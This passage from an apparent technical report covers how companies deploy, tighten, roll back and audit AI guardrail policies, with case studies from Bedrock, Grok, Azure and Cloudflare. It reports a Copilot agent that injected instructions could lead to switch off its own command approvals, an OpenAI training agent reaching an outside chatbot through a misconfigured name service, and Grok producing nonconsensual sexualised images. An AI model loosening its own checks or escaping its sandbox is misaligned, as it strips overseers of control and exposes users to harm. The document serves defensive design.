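A mistake in the central policy can also affect every team at once. According to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*, a malformed guardrail identifier makes all Bedrock calls fail across the target organisation. The April announcement lists "non-enforcement of safeguards" as another possible result of a wrong identifier, so some mistakes may let requests through unchecked. AWS advises administrators to attach a new policy to a few accounts first and check that it works. The check should include a request that the guardrail ought to block, since an ordinary request would succeed even without a guardrail.

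*[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that AWS has also been able to run guardrails on an agent's tool calls at a gateway since June 2026, with no change to the agent's code.

None of these controls covers a model outside Bedrock. A company that uses several providers needs an equivalent control at each one, or a gateway like PayPal's in front of them all.

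### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

In January 2026, a company restricted a Grok feature in one of its products while it kept working in others. Users of X had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of 20,000 sampled images Grok generated on X around the new year showed people in minimal clothing.

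The first restriction came on January 9, when Grok began showing X users a message that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people generate images without one. According to TechSpot, the change on X stopped free users from making requests in public replies, but they could still edit images on the desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the X app.

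On January 14, X announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, DW reported. The measures applied to all users, including paid subscribers. X also said it was blocking users in places where such images are illegal from generating them through the Grok account and "in Grok in X". Matthews (2026) pointed out that the announcement didn't mention the standalone Grok site.

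| Where people used Grok | January 9 | January 14 | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies from the Grok account on X | Paid subscribers only | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | Far fewer such images |
| Elsewhere on X | Editing still available to free users | Block where such images are illegal | The chatbot on X still altered photos of a man |
| Grok's own app and website | No new restriction | Not mentioned in the announcement | Still produced such images |

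The restrictions seem to have worked where they applied. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. The paid-only rule, or changes that X made before announcing them, may have caused some of that drop.

Grok still produced far more explicit images outside X. WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reports that WIRED journalists used free accounts on Grok's website in Britain and the United States to remove clothing from photographs of men. An X spokesperson understood the geographic block to cover "both its app and website", where "its" could refer to X or Grok. If it refers to Grok, the tests suggest that the block wasn't working in Britain.

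Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not agreed. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on January 14–16 and 29 of 43 on January 27–28. The samples are small, so the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

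The gap therefore lasted at least two weeks after the announcement. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a separate test in which a reporter altered photographs of himself on the Grok app, the website and the chatbot interface inside X. The website didn't require an account. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED had found dozens of nonconsensual sexualised images and videos at public Grok.com links. The site hides when they were made, so the finding is better evidence that Grok was still hosting such material than that it was still making it.

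X and xAI have not explained where they put the restrictions. The pattern suggests that the limits were in X's connection to Grok rather than in the image service behind all the products. In July 2025, xAI said that a fault in Grok's instructions was confined to its integration with X. A similar separation may have limited the January fix to X.

It's also unclear whether this was a bypass. If xAI meant the rule to cover every product, its app and website served requests without a required check. If xAI meant it only for X, the checks worked as intended and the policy was too narrow. xAI's public promise didn't settle this, because it named an account and didn't list the products covered.

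A check in the shared image service would have covered all the products, including any that xAI launched later. Products may still need different rules, since an adults-only app might reasonably permit images that a public social network doesn't. The shared service could enforce a minimum, such as no sexualised images of real people without their consent, and each product could add stricter rules. Bedrock's organisation-wide guardrails work this way.

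The regulator's coverage was uneven too. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, was investigating X but not xAI, which provides the standalone Grok. It said images a chatbot makes without searching the internet generally fall outside the law, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot.

### Agents on a user's own machine

A gateway helps less with an agent that acts on somebody's laptop, because the agent's actions there don't go through it. A coding agent, for example, sends a description of the task to the model through the gateway, the model replies with a command, and the agent's program runs that command directly on the laptop.

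PayPal's gateway captures some of this because it records which tools a model has called, and it uses those records to recommend removing tools that a developer never needs. Sasidharan and colleagues describe a companion platform that controls which tools AI clients can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard connection. Commands that run locally don't need that connection, so their enforcement point has to be on the laptop, usually in the agent's own program.

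Companies can manage Claude Code's settings centrally, but changes take time to arrive. Each copy checks for new settings every hour, so if an administrator forbids a command at 10:05, a copy that last checked at 10:00 will allow it until 11:00. Central settings also have to override the developer's own settings and any that come with a project. Otherwise, somebody could loosen the rules by adding a file to a shared repository.

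A 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot showed that an agent can loosen the checks on its own actions. Copilot's coding agent normally asked the user before running a command, but it could change the setting that controlled whether it had to ask. Hostile instructions in something the agent read could therefore lead it to turn off approvals and run commands without asking. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

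The agent had changed its own policy. An enforcement point that treated the settings file like any other project file would have handled the change as an ordinary edit. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice implies that the settings that restrict an agent should be kept where the agent can't change them, such as in a file owned by a separate administrator account. An agent usually runs with its user's permissions, so this works only if the user doesn't have administrator rights or the agent can't use them.

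Even then, a developer who controls the laptop can install a different agent or an altered copy of the approved one. Central settings prevent mistakes and make deliberate evasion harder, but not impossible. For the actions that matter most, the company should add a second check at the system being changed, where it doesn't depend on the state of the laptop. For example, the code repository can reject changes that haven't been reviewed, and the payment service can reject requests that don't come through the refund filter.

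In an emergency, the gateway can also stop an agent that relies on it for access to a model. The agent can't plan another step without a model, so it will soon stop once the gateway refuses its requests, even if the agent's settings are an hour out of date.

### One checkpoint for several agents

Checking each agent separately can miss harm that arises only from their combined actions. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts the figures into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, and the sales agent may have no information about where the figures came from.

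The OpenAgentFlow system uses one checkpoint for all agents. It converts clicks, tool calls and other actions into a common format, so one rule can cover an email however an agent sends it. The checkpoint also records sensitive values and where it first detected them. If a figure from the payroll system later appears in an outgoing email, a rule can block the email.

The checkpoint relies on what it has observed and doesn't accept an agent's claim about where data came from as proof. The system handled 19 of 20 tests of this boundary correctly, including attempts to forge or remove the record of a value's source. It can still miss a sensitive value that an agent has disguised, for instance by writing it in an unusual form.

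On the benchmark of 1,220 actions mentioned earlier, the full system caught about 340 of the 352 unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 17 of the 868 safe ones. When the language model from its last stage judged every action directly, it caught about 347 unsafe actions but stopped 99 safe ones. The full system therefore raised 82 fewer false alarms but missed about seven more unsafe actions. That is a good tradeoff for routine office work, but for large payments a company might accept more false alarms to catch more unsafe actions.

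Results were weaker on emulated Android phones, where agents operated real screens. The checkpoint stopped 33 of 40 attacks and wrongly blocked 2 of 58 harmless actions. Two more runs left no usable record of what the agent had done, so the researchers excluded them. A company that needs complete coverage should treat such a run as a failure, because an action without a record may have bypassed the checkpoint.

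### When the policy changes during a task

A shared checkpoint can still apply an outdated policy if it approves a whole task at the start, because a threshold tightened during the task would not take effect until the task finished.

The risk grows with the time between the check and the action. If policy updates arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, the chance of at least one in a period *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). With ten updates a day, a three-hour task has about a 71% chance of still running when the policy changes. If the filter checks each refund 50 milliseconds before payment, the chance that an update arrives in between is about six in a million. Both figures are rough because updates cluster in working hours and during attacks, but checking each action still removes most of the risk.

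He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, propose a way to remove the rest. They point out that an agent may reason for several seconds before it acts, while the data, documents, permissions and policies behind its decision change. An ordinary database can keep its own records consistent during a transaction, but it doesn't know that a policy stored elsewhere has changed. Their design works roughly like this:

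1. Trusted software records every input that the agent sees, including the version of the policy.
2. The agent proposes an action. It can ask for extra restrictions, but it can't choose which policy applies or drop a required approval.
3. Trusted software works out exactly what the action would change and which approvals it needs, then seals this record so that nobody can alter it.
4. Just before the action takes effect, a gate locks the relevant data and policy against changes and checks the action against the current policy. If the current policy requires different approvals, the gate aborts the action, and the software has to prepare a new record.
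5. The lock stays in place until the action is permanent. The agent then gets a receipt and can treat the action as done.

The lock in steps 4 and 5 distinguishes this from a simple recheck, because no update can arrive between the check and the action.

He and Yu offer a strict and a looser version of the guarantee. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve refunds above $500, so the agent offers a customer a partial refund of $480 to avoid the wait. Before the agent pays, the company raises the limit to $1,000. The new policy allows a $480 refund, but the agent's reason for choosing that amount no longer holds. The strict version would reject the payment because an input to the agent's decision has changed. The looser version can allow the payment if it is acceptable under the current policy and data.

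The looser version is enough for most guardrails, which are meant to limit what an agent does. The strict version makes more sense when the agent's reasoning matters too, as in a loan decision. But it would reject more actions, and an agent might keep restarting on a busy day and never finish.

The prototype prevented every fault the researchers injected in 28 test sequences and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit. The researchers designed both the system and the sequences, so the results are better evidence that the prototype follows its own rules than that the rules cover every real situation. The guarantee also assumes that everyone who changes the policy respects the lock. An administrator who writes directly to the database could still change the policy between the check and the payment.

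Locking the policy can delay an urgent tightening, because the update has to wait until any action that has already passed the check finishes. If a payment takes two seconds, the delay hardly matters. The gate needs a time limit in case the payment service stops responding. When the limit is reached, the gate releases the lock and treats the payment as uncertain until somebody has checked it.

Some exchanges have no clear point for rechecking the policy. PayPal's voice calls can last 30 minutes, and the gateway forwards the audio as it arrives. Sasidharan and colleagues don't describe any policy recheck during a call, so a new restriction might not affect calls already in progress. A company could recheck at fixed intervals, or whenever the voice agent tries to use a tool.

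Rechecking can also stop a task halfway. Suppose the agent cancels an order under the old policy, and the new policy then blocks the refund. The customer now has neither the product nor the money, although each decision followed the policy in force at the time. Keeping the old policy for the whole task would avoid this but would let through the payments that the security team wanted to stop. It is better to check the cancellation and refund as a single action, or to pass the half-finished case to a person.

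## Emergency changes, maintenance work and rollbacks

The people who maintain a check on policy updates are often the best able to bypass it because they have the access. During an attack or an outage, they also have a good reason to hurry. *Design for Recovery* (Joyner, McCune and colleagues) reports that a meaningful fraction, though not most, of Google's outages from 2015 to 2018 came from one person acting alone with no engineering or procedural check. Microsoft and Cloudflare each had an outage in late 2025 that began when authorised staff bypassed the normal safeguards.

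### Azure Front Door, October 9, 2025

On October 7, an Azure Front Door customer changed a configuration, and a defect in the control plane turned the change into metadata that the servers couldn't handle. ConfigShield, the system that releases changes in stages, stopped the metadata from spreading. Two days later, engineers tried to clear the stuck metadata by hand. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the cleanup bypassed ConfigShield, and the metadata moved past the canary sites to the next stage. There it triggered a dormant bug that crashed servers at some sites. The outage affected availability mainly in Europe (about 6%) and Africa (about 16%).

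According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the cleanup started at 07:30 UTC and first affected customers at 07:50. The outage peaked at 09:15, and Front Door was fully available again at 12:50. At 09:04, engineers traced the crashes to a "previously identified" bug. If they had identified it before the cleanup, they had reason to know that the metadata was dangerous.

Tiwari and colleagues don't mention any emergency that prompted the cleanup. The staff may have seen it as housekeeping rather than a configuration change. Microsoft has since changed its procedures and tools so that nobody can bypass ConfigShield, even for internal maintenance. Any cleanup now goes through the same stages and health checks as a customer's change. That would probably have prevented this outage, since ConfigShield had already blocked the same metadata once.

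The emergency response led to a second outage that day. At 11:59, engineers routed traffic for the Azure Portal and other management websites around Front Door. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) on the portals records that staff began moving the traffic back at 19:39 and the portals started failing four minutes later. Modern Work Mindset's *Azure Front Door as Single Point of Failure* (2025) explains that automation scripts had removed a required configuration value because they used an older interface that didn't include it.

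The same thing could happen to the refund filter. A maintenance script written before the rule about new customers' accounts might save the policy without that rule. A strict loader would reject that policy if the rule's field is mandatory. The team should also test the rollback from an emergency change before relying on it.

### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

In early December 2025, Cloudflare began enlarging a memory buffer in its firewall from 128 KB to 1 MB to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The buffer holds the body of each web request while the firewall checks it for attacks. The change went out through the company's gradual deployment system (Cloudflare, 2025).

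During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the larger buffer. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds.

The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of test rules. Cloudflare has a killswitch for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems, and it correctly skipped this one. But later code tried to read the result that an "execute" rule normally produces, and it failed because there was none. The bug had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the killswitch on an "execute" rule.

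At 08:47 UTC, websites that used Cloudflare's managed rules and ran on its older proxy began returning errors. These sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The outage lasted 25 minutes.

Cloudflare reports that staff followed the written procedure for the killswitch. That procedure didn't require a gradual rollout, so nobody bypassed a required check. Cloudflare had used the killswitch in several earlier incidents, so the engineers had reason to trust it. Disciplining them or telling them to be more careful would still have left engineers able to use the killswitch without a gradual rollout in the next incident.

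Making the change quickly also had no benefit, since the tool wasn't harming anyone. Cloudflare's automated alerts led it to declare an incident at 08:50, three minutes after the change went out. If the engineers had first turned the tool off on 1% of servers and waited ten minutes, and the alerts had worked on that small share, only about 0.3% of traffic would have failed.

Fast distribution did help with the repair. Engineers started to revert the change at 09:11, and the revert reached every server within about a minute. Most of the 25 minutes had passed by the time they started. Cloudflare later acknowledged that in both the November and December outages, its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed. Circular dependencies made this worse, because some internal systems relied on the services that had failed. Cloudflare's controls were therefore too strict during the repair,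 although they had been too loose when it came to turning off a test tool.

### Snapstone and the backup routes

Cloudflare's remedy for the first problem is Snapstone, its gradual release system for configuration changes. A team can use it for a data file, like the one behind the November outage, or for a single control flag, like the one that turned off the test tool. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. Teams choose which settings to bring into Snapstone, so its coverage depends on someone recognising that a setting is dangerous.

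To address the second problem, Cloudflare widened its break-glass access, which had been limited to a handful of people and a few tools. The company built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts. More than 200 people took part in a drill on April 7, 2026.

Part of this repair programme caused another outage. Cloudflare can announce customers' own internet addresses for them, and staff used to remove those addresses by hand on request. Cloudflare (2026) explains that engineers automated the removal because manual work so close to production was risky. On February 20, 2026, a bug in the automated task removed addresses that were still in use. Cyber Security News reports that the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes and affected 25% of the addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare.

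Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) argues that cleanup is always dangerous, because people can only be fairly sure that something is no longer in use. This is especially true of guardrails, because a filter rule that has blocked nothing for a year may be obsolete or may guard against a rare and very serious request. Removing the rule loosens the policy, so a cleanup script should send each deletion through the same gate as any other update. The gate could also refuse any automated cleanup that deletes more than a few rules at once.

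Gergely argues in *The Pulse* that gradual configuration rollouts don't make much sense for smaller companies, because they take a lot of work to build and slow down every deployment. That is a fair objection to building something like Snapstone for three servers, but a small company can still require its emergency changes to go through the normal loader, which needs no staged rollout.

### A break-glass procedure

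Suppose the attack described earlier, in which a message that scores about 0.6 wins fraudulent refunds, begins at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The security team wants to lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, but the full tests take 100 minutes. The prepared emergency policy described earlier would stop the attack at once by turning off refunds. If the company can't accept that on a holiday weekend, it could use a procedure like this:

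1. An on-call engineer from the guardrail or security team opens an emergency request and links it to the ticket for the incident. Other employees can't open one.
2. A second person reads the exact change, from 0.7 to 0.5, and approves it. The engineer who wrote the change can't be the approver.
3. Both people sign an emergency authorisation for the bundle with that digest. It can replace the results of the long behaviour tests, but no other evidence.
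4. The usual loader runs all its other checks, from the digest to the sample requests.
5. The policy goes to a small group of enforcement points, then to the rest after five minutes. The authorisation covers only this policy, for the refund agent.
6. The system immediately alerts the central security team and the owner of the refund product.
7. The authorisation expires after four hours.
8. The pipeline starts the skipped tests as soon as the policy is live, and the team reviews the whole case within a week.

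The list of people in step 1 has to be short, but long enough that someone on it is always available. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, recommend that break-glass access generally go only to the reliability engineers who keep a system running. They also limit some break-glass network access to "panic rooms", places with extra physical security. Cloudflare's experience suggests that a company can restrict access too much. For the refund filter, a rota that always has two people on call would be enough.

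The second approver may find it hard to refuse a request from a manager or from someone standing over their desk, to use two examples from Barrett and colleagues. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. It also helps to show the approver one specific change, because they can judge whether a value of 0.5 is sensible but can't predict what a colleague will do with an hour of administrator access.

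Step 4 is stricter than common practice in software deployment. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes an override that lets customers deploy a program their policy would otherwise block. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a similar emergency flag for the company's own engineers. They must give a justification, which the system logs with a snapshot of the code, and the system notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, another check looks for running programs that don't meet their policy, including those deployed with the flag.

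Google accepts this because its first priority in an outage is to restore service, and the flag is also a backup in case the check fails. A guardrail should keep some checks even in an emergency, since fraudsters could steal more than $1 million in a day at the $48,000 an hour assumed earlier. The tutorial *Hotfix workflow and breakglass* is a closer model, with an emergency route that takes 5 to 15 minutes and keeps the security scan but skips the slow integration tests.

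Joyner and colleagues recommend using the regular release system for emergencies, "turned up to maximum". Engineers then use the emergency route every week and know that it works. At Cloudflare, by contrast, the killswitch was a separate route, and its first use on a new type of rule caused the outage.

If the emergency route uses the normal loader, a broken loader blocks emergency updates as well as routine ones. The team therefore needs a way to stop the harm without loading a policy. For refunds, the payment service could stop accepting the filter's credential, so no refunds would go out until the loader worked again.

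The alert in step 6 matters because attackers can use an emergency route too. Google Cloud's security product reports break-glass deployments as possible threats, under the heading *Defense Evasion*. Google warns that these events need to be rare, because otherwise investigators may be unable to tell an attacker from a hurried engineer. Barrett and colleagues write that a team at Google might review the past week's break-glass uses at its weekly meeting. If engineers keep using the emergency route for the same task, the normal route probably lacks something they need.

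An expiry is itself a change, so the system should roll it out in stages. The Azure gateway outage of September 2026, mentioned earlier, began when a temporary restriction on updates expired. Microsoft reports that many held-back updates then resumed within a short time. The surge of restarts and requests overwhelmed a control plane that an earlier change had already slowed.

The team also has to decide what happens to the policy when the authorisation expires. If the filter automatically returned to 0.7 at 6 a.m., the attackers could resume. A tightened policy should therefore stay in force while the system sends the policy's owner increasingly urgent reminders. An emergency loosening should end on time, and the stricter policy should take effect again.

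### Tightening and loosening

In the example above, a change that tightens the policy skips the long tests. Skipping them for a change that loosens the policy is much harder to justify, because waiting generally does less harm and a mistake does more.

Suppose the filter handles 10,000 refund calls a day, and each delayed honest refund costs the company $20 in support work and goodwill. At $48,000 an hour, waiting 100 minutes for tests of the new threshold of 0.5 costs $80,000. If the update is faulty and blocks every refund for 20 minutes, it delays about 140 customers and costs $2,800. The company should therefore deploy the update without the long tests, even if it suspects a fault.

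Suppose an engineer wants to raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 because customers are complaining. If 1% of calls score in that range, waiting 100 minutes delays about seven refunds and costs $140. If the new threshold lets in fraud at $48,000 an hour and nobody notices for a day, the company loses about $1.15 million. Even a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $11,500, about 80 times the cost of waiting.

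The company can also find and undo a mistake more easily when the filter becomes too strict than when it becomes too lenient. Customers whose refunds are blocked complain, and the company can pay them later. Fraudsters don't report a lenient filter, and the company may be unable to recover the money they take.

As described earlier, software can determine whether a change to a threshold or an explicit rule makes the policy stricter or looser, but it can't do this for a prompt edit. An urgent prompt edit should therefore get no exemption, even if it only adds a prohibition. In an emergency, the team should restrict the agent's tools or add a filter rule, and leave the prompt edit for the next day.

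A change that makes a system stricter can still do serious damage, as protective work did at Cloudflare. Joyner and colleagues give an even clearer example, the list of login credentials that a server should no longer accept. Adding entries only makes the system stricter, but a list of every credential would lock everyone out, including the people trying to repair the system. In their safeguard, each server refuses any list that revokes its own credentials. All servers would ignore a list that revoked all their credentials, so an attacker's best option would be to revoke half.

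Step 4 of the break-glass procedure protects the refund filter in a similar way if the sample requests include ordinary refunds that must go through. The loader would then reject a threshold of 0.05 because it would block those refunds. The prepared policy that turns refunds off would need an exemption from those samples, which is one reason to approve the policy in advance.

A subtler mistake would block only some honest customers, and the company might not notice for days. If the filter logs its scores, the team can count the recent calls that a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked but 0.7 allowed. At 10,000 calls a day, the last hour contains about 417 calls, so the count takes seconds and a person can read any doubtful cases. Every emergency tightening should include this check.

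The argument also assumes that a refusal does little harm. That may not hold for a chatbot that people turn to in a mental health crisis, because a stricter filter could cut off someone who urgently needs an answer. Neither tightening nor loosening the filter is safe there, so the company should prepare and test its emergency policies in advance instead of relying on a shortcut.

### Rolling back a policy

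When an update causes trouble, engineers usually go back to the previous version, which is often right. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, reports that Google's reliability engineers have seen so many outages from new releases that they now assume every release may contain a bug. But a rollback is also a policy update, so it needs a check like any other.

Rolling back to an older policy may remove a protection that the company now needs. Suppose version 45 of a refund policy adds a rule against a new attack but accidentally blocks all refunds in euros. Returning to version 44 would restore the euro refunds but also make the attack possible again. It would be safer to queue the euro refunds while the team tests a version 46 that corrects the mistake and keeps the new rule.

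The older policy may also be wrong for the current model. If the company has replaced the classifier since version 44, a message that used to score 0.8 might now score 0.6, and the old threshold of 0.7 would let it through. An old system prompt might omit a prohibition because the earlier model refused such requests without being told. The signature rules described earlier require the team to reissue the old contents under a new version number, with tests on the current model.

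Joyner and colleagues consider two simple rules for rollbacks and reject both. Allowing any rollback lets an attacker restore a version with a known weakness, and forbidding all of them leaves no way back from a faulty update. They suggest giving each release a security number, which goes up only when the release contains an important protection. Each release also sets a minimum security number. The system remembers the highest minimum it has seen and refuses anything below it. Applied to the refund policy, this could look as follows:

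| Version | Change | Security number | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | None | 7 | 7 |
| 45 | Adds the rule against the new attack | 8 | 7 |
| 46 | Corrects the euro mistake and makes the rule mandatory | 8 | 8 |

The team can go back to the contents of version 44 while version 45 is running, because 7 meets the minimum, but not after version 46 loads. The team should raise the minimum only after the new protection has proved stable, since the protection may itself have a fault.

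The team can also keep a list of specific versions that the loader must refuse. Adding a version to the list is quick in an emergency, but the list alone may not stop an attacker from trying older versions until one with a known weakness loads. The security number can also fail to block old contents when the team reissues them, because someone could give them a number that is too high. The team should keep the messages from every past attack in the required tests, so that a reissued version 44 would fail however it was labelled.

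Testing a rollback during an emergency takes time that the team may not have. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because the company's rollback procedures were flawed and had never been tried in a test environment. A guardrail team can avoid this by testing the previous policy every night against the current model and attacks, and signing the results. If the policy passes, the team can reissue it within minutes. If it fails, the team finds out before an emergency that it has no safe version to return to and can prepare one.

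A rollback from 0.9 to 0.7 tightens the filter, so it can use the emergency route, but a rollback from 0.5 to 0.7 loosens it, even though 0.7 was the normal setting last week. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* advises choosing a remedy whose risk fits the severity of the problem, after a risky attempt to relieve an overloaded YouTube caused a cascading failure. If 0.5 is blocking a few honest customers, a person can approve their refunds while the tests run. If it is blocking nearly everyone, the team can return to 0.7 at once, provided the previous night's tests included the message that started the attack and the rest of the policy now stops it; otherwise, the refunds should wait.

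## Auditing which policy is running and who approved it

A loader can block an unapproved policy only if the policy comes through the loader. An administrator might change a threshold directly in a server's memory, or a forgotten server might still run software that predates the loader's checks. An audit looks for such cases by comparing the policies that are running with the ones that people approved. It finds a bypass only after the bypass has begun, so it can't replace the loader's checks, but it can reveal ways around them that their designers didn't foresee.

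### Comparing running and approved policies

Suppose the refund filter runs on 400 servers. The audit goes through these steps:

1. Each server reports the digest of the policy it is using and the time it loaded that policy.
2. An independent job builds a list of approved digests from the signed approvals, not from the policy store.
3. The job compares every report with the list and checks that no server has failed to report.
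4. If a digest isn't on the list, the job raises an alarm or takes the server out of service.

PayPal's display of saved and enforced revisions and Kubernetes' digests of policy files provide the information for step 1, but the operator still has to compare it with the approvals. One morning the job finds the following:

| Servers | Reported digest | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 391 | Version 42 | Approved |
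| 6 | Version 41 | Approved until noon, when the rollout of version 42 should be complete |
| 3 | Not on the list | Unapproved |

Nobody can reconstruct the file from its digest, but the job can compare the unknown digest with those of all earlier versions. If it matches version 38, the three servers have probably started from an old saved copy. If it matches nothing, somebody may have edited the policy by hand. For version 42, the signed approvals list the people who accepted the change. The three servers have no such record, so investigators would have to find out who had access to them.

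The three servers handle only 0.75% of the traffic, but an attacker who can retry has about an even chance of reaching one of them within 92 attempts if each attempt goes to a random server. The job should also check every server, because a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the three only about 14% of the time.

Taking three servers out of service has little effect on service, so the job can do it automatically. If all 400 fail the comparison, the list may be wrong, and automatic removal would stop every refund. A sensible rule is to remove up to 20 servers automatically and alert a person if more fail. An attacker could then avoid automatic removal by changing 21 servers, so the person on call needs a quick way to stop all refunds, such as having the payment service reject the filter's credential.

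A server that doesn't report should count as a mismatch. The payment service's record of which machines use the filter's credential is a better inventory than the filter team's own list, because it includes machines the team has forgotten.

### How long a bad policy can run

If the job checks every *T* minutes, alerting someone takes *a* minutes, and responding takes *s* minutes, a bad policy that stays in place can run for at most *T* + *a* + *s* minutes. At 10,000 refund calls a day, the three servers handle about 75 of them, so a daily check could let the bad policy decide about 75 refunds before anyone noticed. With a check every five minutes and automatic removal within another minute, the expected number is about 0.3.

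Frequent checks help less if the response is slow. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a badly configured name service to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. Instant detection would have shortened that by at most 15 minutes.

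OpenAI's Control Room system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having an off switch. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because servers store an earlier permission to run instead of checking it each time, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975. An audit job could use a similar control to cut off a server running an unapproved policy.

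Periodic checks can also miss a policy. If somebody loads a policy for one minute and then restores the approved one, a check every five minutes has a 20% chance of catching it. Each server should therefore report every policy it has loaded since the last check, with a running count so that a gap is obvious. It should also log the policy's digest with each decision, much as Uber logs the policy version.

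### What the digest has to cover

A matching digest is reassuring only if it covers everything that determines the decision. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied deployments that read other files besides the approved one. In 20 public code repositories, 542 commits changed at least one file that the deployment read. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking its digest would not have detected the change.

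These were ordinary edits, but an attacker could make one too. In a local copy of one repository, Hossen changed one line in a settings file to lower the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved policy file was unchanged and passed the check.

The exact percentage may not apply elsewhere, because Hossen chose repositories whose deployments read several files, and one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits. Without that repository, the share falls to 43.6%, which is still far too high for a check meant to be complete.

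Packing the refund policy into a bundle solves much of this problem, because the digest covers the whole bundle. The digest doesn't cover anything the filter fetches separately, such as an emergency flag or a list of trusted customers, so the server should include these in the set of files it reports on. Covering more files means approving more changes, but the extra work seems acceptable. In Hossen's repositories, an approval covering every relevant file would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten.

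Hossen also asked two coding agents to record which files an approval should cover. They computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records, but two records for a deployment with 42 infrastructure files left out all of them and looked just as valid as the others. Hossen therefore recommends that the checker compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it read.

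The audit job also needs protection from the people and programs it checks. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a verifier that recomputes digests. In tests, it rejected forged, outdated and altered records. But the verifier shared a machine and a user account with the process that published the results, and the scheduler had an administrator's token. An attacker with that access could have bypassed the verifier. The refund filter's audit job should run on separate machines managed by a team that can't edit refund policies.

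Even an independent job can receive a false report, because a server with altered software can report the digest of version 42 while using a different policy. The job can make this harder by also sending each server a test refund that scores 0.82 and confirming that the server blocks it. Software that detects the tests could still block them while applying a different policy to real refunds, which is one reason to use the hardware proofs described below.

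### Checking an agent at the start of each task

An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt and tools as well as its filter. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that a company store a digest of each agent's definition when it registers the agent. At the start of every task, a separate policy engine recomputes the digest from the running definition. If the digests differ, the engine can reject the agent before it takes any steps. Each legitimate edit to a prompt or tool requires a new registration, which retires the old version.

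This would catch an agent that had changed its own settings during an earlier task, as GitHub Copilot's agent could in 2025. It would also prevent harm that a later audit could only discover. Kaptein and colleagues make the same distinction, and regard checking logs afterwards as a fallback for companies that can't intercept an agent's actions. Their paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence about how often the check would find a real problem or stop an agent needlessly.

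Because the check runs only once per task, an agent on a three-hour task could run with a changed definition for almost three hours. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) suggests freezing an agent's skills, which are packages of instructions it can load, for a whole session. If the agent tries to change one, a person must decide whether to allow it. The log records the content's digest before and after the change and the person's decision, including a refusal. Refused attempts help an auditor find agents that need attention, such as one that has tried six times to remove its refund limit, even though its definition still matches the approved one.

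Freezing the definition doesn't help if the company withdraws its approval halfway through the task. Like He and Yu, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) therefore recommends rechecking both the policy's digest and the approval's validity just before an important action.

A digest of the definition also misses changes outside it, such as a provider's new model under an old name.

### Public logs of signatures

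An auditor who wants to know who approved a policy needs records that nobody can rewrite without detection. A simple method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes its digest, so every later entry must also change to keep the chain consistent. Somebody who controls the whole log could still rebuild it undetected from the altered entry onwards, unless an outsider has kept a copy of a later digest.

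Public logs solve this by letting many outsiders keep such copies. Sigstore runs one called Rekor for software signatures. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' digests in pairs, level by level, until a single digest covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one digest per level of the tree, about log₂ *n* for *n* entries, or about 20 for a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

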